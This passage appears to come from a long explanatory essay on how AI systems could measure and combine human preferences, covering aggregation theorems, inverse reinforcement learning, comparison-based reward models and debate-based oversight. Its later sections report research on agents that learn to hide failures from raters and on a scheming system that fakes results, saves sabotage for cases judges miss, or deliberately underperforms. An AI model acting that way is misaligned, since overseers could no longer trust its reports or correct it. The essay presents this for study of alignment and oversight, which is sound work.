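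Finally, the result needs some authority over people as they are now. If the system reports that an idealised Mr. Benjamin wants no cigarette, the real one can reasonably ask why that should matter to him. Yudkowsky holds that a human helper shouldn't extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree to, since people are bad at it and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, and wants people's distant future selves to have more power to stop things than to start them. An 80% chance that those future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

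A reader's comment on the Arbital page raises the philosopher David Sobel's objection that an idealised adviser might find its original self's life so inferior to its own that it recommends death. The commenter would limit the adviser to knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time. That seems better, but it requires the designer to make another decision about what counts as an improvement.

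A proposal based on extrapolated wishes must also specify whose wishes count. Arbital includes everyone alive, even infants and uncontacted tribes, and leaves out animals and the dead unless the living would want them included. It defends this as a simple line that people can agree on in advance. Another commenter doubts that the choice is so obvious, since a rich person might prefer to weight people by their current influence, an old-fashioned person might include everybody who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* describes the same tension between weighting people equally and weighting them by power. Researchers, investors and governments would lose most of their influence under equal weights, so equal weights could fail if the aim is to prevent a fight over AI.

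### Ann, Bob and the missing unit

Even a flawless model of everybody's wishes wouldn't settle how to combine them. We can learn a lot about one person from their preferences. Suppose Bob likes option Y best and X least, and doesn't care whether he gets Z for certain or takes a gamble with a 90% chance of Y and a 10% chance of X. If X is worth 0 to him and Y is worth 1, Z has to be worth 0.9. But values of 0, 100 and 90 for X, Y and Z describe his preferences equally well, and so do –5, 5 and 4. Bob would make the same choices on any of these scales, so his choices can't show whether one of his points matters as much as one of Ann's.

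| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Raw sum | 10 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Sum after scaling each person to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The raw sum picks X, and the scaled sum picks Z. If the designer multiplies Bob's utilities by some number before adding them to Ann's, X wins for any multiplier below about 4.4, Z wins between 4.4 and 60, and Y wins above 60, even though Ann's and Bob's preferences stay the same.

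Scaling everyone to the same range assumes that the gap between the best and worst option matters equally to everyone, which is hard to believe if Ann's options determine whether she will walk again and Bob's determine what he has for lunch. The result also depends on which options are on the list. If we add an option V that nobody would choose, worth 0 to Ann and –9 to Bob, Bob's range becomes as wide as Ann's. The scaled differences between his other options then shrink to a tenth of their previous size, and X beats Z by 1.9 to 1.59.

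The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding up is, in a sense, the only option. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the social ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the social ranking must follow a weighted sum:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

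A constant can be added without changing the ranking. If society also prefers any change that somebody wants and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utilities get. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 1, 10 or 100 satisfies all its conditions, but ranks X, Z or Y highest respectively. The theorem also doesn't show that these utilities measure welfare, since they only encode choices between gambles. And it takes the list of people as given.

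The proposals for idealised wishes depend heavily on this missing unit. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, which requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes. Oesterheld acknowledges that *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences although 2*u* counts for more in the sum, and says he will ignore the problem. But his formula still sets a scale, because it includes both *u* and 2*u* among a pattern's possible goals. Both predict the same behaviour, so only the prior determines how much weight each gets. If the prior favours short descriptions, as he suggests, how much somebody's wishes count could depend on how briefly a programming language can express them.

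Economists adopted preferences partly to avoid making comparisons between people. An AI that adds up people's preferences has to make those comparisons, and has to base them on something other than preferences.

### One man against eight billion

*Variance normalisation* is a more sophisticated way to set the scale. It stretches or shrinks each person's utilities until everyone's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. In the example of Ann and Bob, the result is Z. Thomas Cederborg's forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that using this method in a powerful AI would be disastrous, even if the AI had a perfect utility function for every person.

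In the post's example, a man gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to all the others. If there are *n* options, and his favourite is worth 1 and the rest 0, his standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1/√n. After rescaling, his favourite is worth about √n more than anything else. If an ordinary woman values half the options at 1 and half at 0, her standard deviation is ½, so after rescaling the most she can gain or lose is 2. The man outvotes *N* people like her when √n is greater than 2*N*.

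For eight billion people, this takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is few for an AI that could build any possible successor. In one family of successors in the post, each person's delegate gets anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, so varying just two delegates' votes produces about 10⁴⁰ options. The man then gets his favourite even if everybody else considers it the worst possible outcome.

The result would be the same if no such person existed but the AI misread one person in eight billion as having these preferences, so this design can tolerate almost no error of that kind. A designer could try treating similar options as one, but someone would then have to decide what counts as similar. According to the post, however, the method causes much less trouble in its other use, helping one person weigh several moral theories.

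Cederborg also found a serious problem in a published version of coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital suggests resolving disagreements with Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for each person bargain over what to do. They bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that each has a small chance of becoming dictator. This favours people who sincerely want to hurt others. Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note that he added to the page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, the most that anyone else can expect is:

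0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (–100) = –0.01

Everyone else would do slightly better by accepting an outcome worth nothing to them, so the 1% can take the entire future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement the proposal.

The obvious repairs also have problems, according to Cederborg's post. A rule could limit delegates to voting for actions that make nobody worse off, but among billions of people no such actions exist. If the lottery were removed, a united 51% who mildly like the idea could have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. A designer could also cap how bad an outcome can count as being for one person, which would weaken the threat, but setting the cap is another choice about scale. In Cederborg's view, these problems all arise because an AI that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about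 each person, who has no meaningful say in which preferences it adopts.

In the discussion of the post, one reader objects that developers are much more likely to start with an AI that follows instructions. Cederborg answers that this could be the first step towards an AI that serves everybody, and Arbital does recommend starting with a more limited system. A better defence of extrapolated volition might be that people who want to torture heretics would stop wanting to if they knew more and had thought longer. This depends on the premise about convergence, for which there is no evidence.

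### Rankings that go in circles

Suppose somebody did find a common unit. Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives still shouldn't have a utility function. His argument uses results from population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people will exist. He isn't very worried about Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can turn people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. He thinks AI systems may escape it, partly because they might be able to compare different people's preferences, though this assumes the missing unit.

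One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions that most people would find reasonable. They conflict as follows:

1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Call it A, and say that everyone in it has welfare 100.
2. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a crowd of people at welfare 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse than A.
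3. Now put everybody at welfare 2. If the crowd is large enough, this more equal population is at least as good as the one before.
4. Raise everybody to 3, which is clearly better.

The huge population at welfare 3 is therefore better than A. But a life at welfare 3 is barely worth living, so A is at least as good as that population. More accurate welfare figures wouldn't help, because the example already assumes perfect ones. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes up Eckersley's argument and quotes another theorem of this type, with five conditions.

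Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to give up one of the conditions while there is so little agreement about which one. The same theorems apply to compromises between moral theories. He prefers to make the objective uncertain. One version lets the AI treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. It has to do this for at least two steps of the circle, because if only one step were open, the others would settle it. Another version gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four steps above, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with n + 1 steps, that 25% becomes 1/(n + 1).

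He admits it is hard to say what an uncertain system should do. It could do nothing, choose at random, look for a better option or ask a human, but none of these is ideal. When two patients need the last bed, doing nothing is also a decision, and asking a human leaves the hospital to solve the measurement problem. He also conjectures that powerful AIs with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that AIs with uncertain goals won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the second is doubtful because power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI that is unsure of its goal may still seek it.

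The theorems matter most for decisions that change who will exist, and helping Mr. Benjamin decide about nicotine patches isn't such a decision. Eckersley replies that a system that allocates doctors' time affects how long people live and how many children they have. This is true, but a hospital could probably use such a system for years without facing anything like the choice between population A and a vast, barely happy one.

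In his view, learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the conflict if the system still ends up with a complete ranking. Learning from people can also go wrong when the group of people is fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that training on human feedback assumes that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, by Luise Ge and colleagues (2024), treats this training as an election in which annotators vote by comparing pairs of answers. The usual method looks for the reward function that makes their choices most probable. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, this method and many similar ones can rank answer B above answer A even though every annotator prefers A. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

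They also give a rule that never does this, based on how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins. Counting majorities needs no common unit because it ignores how strongly anyone feels, so 51% of annotators who barely care can outvote 49% who care a great deal.

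## Can a machine infer what people want from what they do?

A system could also learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Behaviour is plentiful, and Mr. Benjamin's demands for a cigarette are much easier to observe than what an idealised Mr. Benjamin would want. But people often act against their own wishes, so the system needs a model of how wishes lead to actions, and measuring preferences becomes largely a problem of modelling people's mistakes.

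### Watching and helping

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Google Maps engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

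*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in giving a robot the reward function it infers from people's behavior. First, a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

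They propose an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot does best by finding out what she wants and helping her get it. Its uncertainty about θ is also the basis for the hope that the robot would let her switch it off.

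In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the human makes what she likes best, two paperclips, the robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, and probably well above it, so it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each:

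two paperclips: 2 × 0.52 + 90 × 0.52 = 47.84

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

She gives up 0.04 of her own output to teach the robot something worth 3.2. But this only works if the robot interprets her choice correctly. If someone with a θ of 0.9 carelessly makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how the robot should update its beliefs therefore depends on the human's whole policy, not just on the action it sees, so it needs to know what people with other wishes would have done. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some model of her. The game also assumes that she knows θ, which is doubtful for a patient in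 withdrawal.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the human model matters in the building game Minecraft. Each player sees a blueprint of a house. The AI assistant can't see it and has to work out what to build from the player's moves, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Simulated players that simply maximise reward were poor models of people. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted real people's moves poorly. A simulated player that combined planning with imitation of five recorded people gave better results. Real participants rated the assistant trained with this player 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

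This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but the experiment avoided the hardest part of the measurement problem. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each player a goal, and the reward counted correct and incorrect blocks, so everyone except the assistant knew the target exactly. For chatbots, they suggest having another language model judge whether a conversation completed the user's task, so the measurement would depend on that judge.

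### Learning from comparisons

When raters compare two of a chatbot's answers, developers usually link their choices to a reward with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rewards of the two answers are r(A) and r(B), and β measures how consistent the rater is. When β is 1, a rater picks an answer that is 1 point better 73% of the time, and an answer 3 points better 95% of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse. If raters pick A 73% of the time, developers infer that A is about 1 point better.

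The formula makes strong assumptions about raters' mistakes. It assumes that raters are less consistent when the gap between two answers is small, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes, and this seems realistic. But it also assumes that the better answer always wins more than half the time, so it cannot represent mistakes that consistently favour the worse one. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B has a confident tone that impresses raters as much as an extra point of quality would. Raters then pick A only 38% of the time, and the model's estimate puts B ahead by 0.5. Hiring more raters would only make the developers more confident in this error.

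Bradley–Terry was still a standard assumption in 2026, according to *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), although researchers know many ways it fails. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities matter in different comparisons. Raters also differ from each other, and developers can't work out the mix of raters they have from pairwise choices alone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which raters on balance prefer one pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are higher on average for the other pair.

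Sometimes the model of human choice is wrong about what people are comparing. Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that when people compare two stretches of behaviour, how far each falls short of the best possible predicts their choices better than the total reward in each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this finding to simulate human raters.

Whether a rater has made a mistake depends on what the rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possible purposes. A rater who disagrees with the designer is wrong if the rater's job is to stand in for the designer, possibly right if it is to provide evidence about some independent fact, and right by definition if the raters have the authority to decide.

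### One cigarette, four explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and comparisons all need a model of human error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a machine can't learn this model from behaviour alone. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into actions, and the machine observes only those actions.

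Suppose a nurse could offer Mr. Benjamin either a cigarette or a nicotine patch, and he takes the cigarette. All these explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette 1, patch 0 | Picks the highest reward | Bring cigarettes |
| Cigarette –1, patch 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Keep cigarettes away |
| Both 0 | Takes the cigarette whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
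| Cigarette 0, patch 1 | Picks the highest reward, after withdrawal adds 2 to the cigarette | Help him use the patch |

The top row describes a rational smoker, the second a perfectly anti-rational man with the opposite reward, and the third a man with no goals. The bottom row is roughly what the smoker's doctor might believe.

Watching a person for longer doesn't help. The proof holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Any reward function can still be the right one, because some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

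Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that this doesn't single out the right pair:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
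2. The rational, anti-rational and goalless explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. For example, the goalless one amounts to "do this, whatever the reward". All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Anyone can reverse an explanation by putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. So a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one that gives him exactly the opposite wishes.

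They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the three silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the whole problem. But step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and a machine's inability to tell a wish from its opposite is already a serious problem.

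The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so a system that only has to predict what Mr. Benjamin will do can use any of them. The choice between them matters once the system acts on the reward. Practical methods make an assumption about the planner, usually that people are rational apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

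### Ways to rule out the wrong explanations

One reply is to add assumptions. People constantly judge when others are acting against their own interests, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A designer could build in a few, such as "what people say calmly about their goals is usually true". But the designer has to decide what counts as an error. Mr. Benjamin's doctor might treat the craving as an error, while Clive, the commentator who wanted the team to honour his decisions, might not.

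Economists have relied on such assumptions for decades. The survey by Rawat and Rust shows how many they need, even for people who are rational apart from random noise. With 10 situations and 3 actions, behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but a full description of the person's rewards, beliefs and patience requires 321. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, that their patience is known, and that one action in each situation has a known reward, such as zero for doing nothing. They can then calculate the other rewards from behaviour, but the model can fit that behaviour perfectly even if the assumed reward is wrong.

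A model that perfectly fits what someone does can still mislead when circumstances change. Suppose Mr. Benjamin lies still all day only because moving would damage his spine. A model that assumes he enjoys lying still predicts his behaviour on the ward as well as one that assumes he is protecting his spine. Once he gets a brace that makes walking safe, the first model will wrongly predict that he stays in bed, and a robot that acts on it may keep him there.

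Richer data can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing somebody in two sufficiently different environments, such as before and after the brace, identifies the rewards up to a constant. The proof still requires the right model of noise, and Armstrong and Mindermann's stranger planners fit the behaviour in any number of environments. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes to learn the link between behaviour and reward from tasks where somebody already knows the reward. This should work for games with a score, but for a patient in withdrawal, somebody would first have to know what he really wants.

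Pairwise comparisons can't reveal both an answer's average reward and how much that reward varies, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). If the variation follows a bell curve, adding two absolute questions, such as whether the answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent, is enough to identify both. This fixes a real problem with little extra work, but it doesn't help if a confident tone also makes answers seem more acceptable.

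Another reply is to take assumptions from psychology. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption makes an anti-rational person implausible, since it would be odd to spend scarce effort finding the worst option. The essay says only that this "may" solve the problem.

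Resource rationality is probably the most promising reply, because psychologists can test it on tasks where they know what people are trying to do. However, Armstrong and Mindermann think a related approach, which explains biases as good strategies for our ancestors' environment, would be extremely hard to carry out. That approach also assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Resource rationality may not cover Mr. Benjamin's case either, because it isn't obvious that he wants a cigarette because he lacks time to think.

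### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error these methods tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. The model of a perfectly rational person tolerates no departures. Two models of a noisily rational person tolerate several kinds, but none of the three tolerates even a slight error in the *discount factor*, which determines how much value a reward loses when it comes one step later. Any mistake about the discount factor, however small, makes the worst-case error in the inferred reward at least 0.5 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

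To see why, give every situation an arbitrary score *h*. For a person with discount factor γ, we can add this to the reward at every step without changing the person's behaviour:

γ × h(next situation) − h(current situation)

The additions cancel out over time. But if the person's discount factor is 0.90 and the learner uses 0.91, a remainder of 0.01 × *h* is left at every step. Nothing limits the size of *h*, so the remainder can be much larger than the real reward. An error about how actions change the world can have a similar effect.

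These are worst cases, and a designer could rule out many of them by assuming that people's rewards aren't so strange. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study from 2021 in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models led to smaller ones. The worst-case and experimental findings can both be true if the worst cases are rare.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what a machine can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If we assume only that her average shortfall disappears over time, her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. A model with Bradley–Terry-style noise gives a bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the model is exactly right only if she knows the value of every option perfectly.

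Rawat and Rust report that certain predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so a designer may not always need to know the exact reward. These results make the problem look less hopeless than Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests, because they show which data and assumptions support which conclusions, but a designer still needs a model of the person.

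### Raters who see only part of what happened

The work discussed so far assumes that the person judging knows what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and a rater judges its work from a log. If an installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can choose to hide it. If the log has no message about a program, the rater doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

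To put made-up numbers on this, suppose not trying is worth 0, a failure with an error message –5 and a hidden failure –6. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the silent log gets:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (–6) = –0.6

Since –0.6 is much better than –5, the agent learns in training to hide its errors. Hiding them would stop improving its score only if a rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. Hiding the message is a form of tampering, although the agent never directly alters the ratings or the reward software.

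A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long, tedious logs to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They call the opposite fault *deceptive inflation*, where the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate the results. They prove that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, any inferior behaviour that training favours over the best one must show at least one of these faults.

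Developers could try to correct for what raters believe. In a small simulation with four cases, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. Even knowing those beliefs perfectly isn't always enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so comparisons can't show how much the rater would mind the difference. But when no such ambiguity remains, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate found much less tolerance for errors in the discount factor. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how a wrong model of the world leads to wrong beliefs about the situation, and then to a wrong reward.

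### Roles instead of preferences

All these methods assume that the system should satisfy people's preferences once it knows them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this the "preferentist" approach and divides it into four theses:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
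- A system aligned with one person does whatever best satisfies that person's preferences.
- A system aligned with many people does whatever best satisfies their combined preferences.

The essay disputes all four, and its objections to the first bear most directly on measurement. People make systematic mistakes, and sometimes they have no preference to find. One of the essay's examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these options and still not consider them equally good. If such people split evenly when a rating form requires a choice, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two options equal value.

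The essay proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, rather than preferences, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. A hospital assistant might have to tell Mr. Benjamin the truth about smoking and bone healing, offer him a patch, call a nurse if he seems confused, and otherwise leave the decision to him. It could do most of this without knowing his utility function, which is an advantage because that function is so hard to infer.

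But some of the measurement problem remains. To know when to call the nurse, the assistant has to judge whether the patient is thinking clearly, a judgement that MedEthEx left to the healthcare worker. Patients, nurses and insurers may not agree on what a good assistant does about cigarettes. Even if they agree, somebody still has to check whether the assistant met the standard.

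## Can human judges supply the missing verdict?

A nurse can check a reply to a patient, but probably not a thousand-page plan for the hospital or research in a field she has never studied. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. In two well-known proposals, amplification and debate, a person judges only small questions, and a procedure extends those judgements to large ones. This moves the measurement problem to the person who judges the small questions.

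### From small questions to large ones

In *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person who can't answer a question splits it into subquestions. For example, a hospital manager who doesn't know whether to relax the smoking ban might ask how many patients leave early because of it, and how much worse those patients do. The AI system answers the subquestions, the person combines the answers, and developers train the system on the result. The system can then help with harder questions.

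Amplification relies on people to ask useful subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, which leaves that work to two AI systems that compete to convince a human judge. The idea came from trying to understand amplification better. It depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are in some range. Suppose the range is 0 to 63, where the correct answer is 18, and Alice says 19. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left:

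| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her split | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has checked six additions and one number, and never had to count any primes. The debate would take 40 rounds for a range of about a trillion numbers.

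If Alice's total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob can always dispute that figure. If she had said 18 and split it correctly, he would have had nothing to dispute, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can work for any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length leads to the right answer. If such a judge sees only one system's answer and supporting evidence, it can handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

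In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes when:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice chooses the even-numbered statements (x₀, x₂, …) and Bob chooses the odd-numbered ones (x₁, x₃, …). The formula means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and a response to everything Bob might say, so that the judge H outputs 1.

The theorem assumes that H is an algorithm that returns one bit, always gives the same output for the same input, and never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A mathematician can choose H to suit the problem, but a hospital has to use the people it has. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

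### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computation, which could help a liar if refuting the lie takes far more work than telling it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of questions for human judges also stays constant as the task grows. When developers train a system to draft contracts, for example, a human rater might read the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

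These protocols treat human judgement as an oracle that answers 0 or 1. One version lets the answers vary randomly but assumes each is independent of the others. The debaters must also write out a complete argument that people could in principle check line by line.

The debate about primes takes much less work because Alice and Bob only expand the part they disagree about. But such debates are vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, which have already occurred in experiments. Alice might support a false conclusion with a hundred technical claims, at least one of them false, when neither debater can work out which. Bob knows that she is wrong but can't show where the error is.

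*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing Bob's task. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims, and she has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins, so hiding a flaw where nobody can find it no longer helps her. An honest Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to Alice's.

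However, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose her argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if Bob puts each at 98%, it is only about 13% likely. She can then lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and think people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway. They fixed an error in an early version of their main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

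Newer work further reduces the resources required. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can solve, the judge needs to inspect only a logarithmic number of bits of the transcript. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single AI system instead of two competing ones. But these results don't make the judge's answers more accurate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represents human judgement as a fixed function that returns 0 or 1.

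### A safety case that depends on the judge

The UK AI Security Institute has worked out in some detail what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does AI research in an isolated data centre and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Developers train the system through debate and keep training it while it works. Their safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe in this setting, makes these assumptions about human input and error:

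- On the questions that debates put to them, people's answers have only a limited systematic error.
- The AI model that stands in for human judges has only a limited systematic error compared with the people it imitates.
- Random errors average out over the course of training.
- The trained system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases, and further training keeps this below a slightly larger fraction ε during use.
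- Serious sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and a system with error rate ε won't take that many before the data centre is reset.

For example, if the system takes 2,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.5%, it makes 10 errors on average. That is probably fine if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes 8. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, because a scheming system might save its bad actions for cases the judges can't catch.

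They don't say how much systematic error by the judges would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. Another large gap is that developers can't yet show that a system isn't deliberately underperforming in training.

### Nine judges who make the same mistake

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge. Suppose nine judges each give the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them err on the same question:

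C(9,5) × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴ + C(9,6) × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ + … + 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.02

If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, perhaps because they attended the same medical school, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Real panels are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong on 20% of questions, half the time because of a misconception they all share and half the time because of independent slips. Voting corrects nearly all the slips, but the panel would still be wrong about 10% of the time, even with nine hundred judges.

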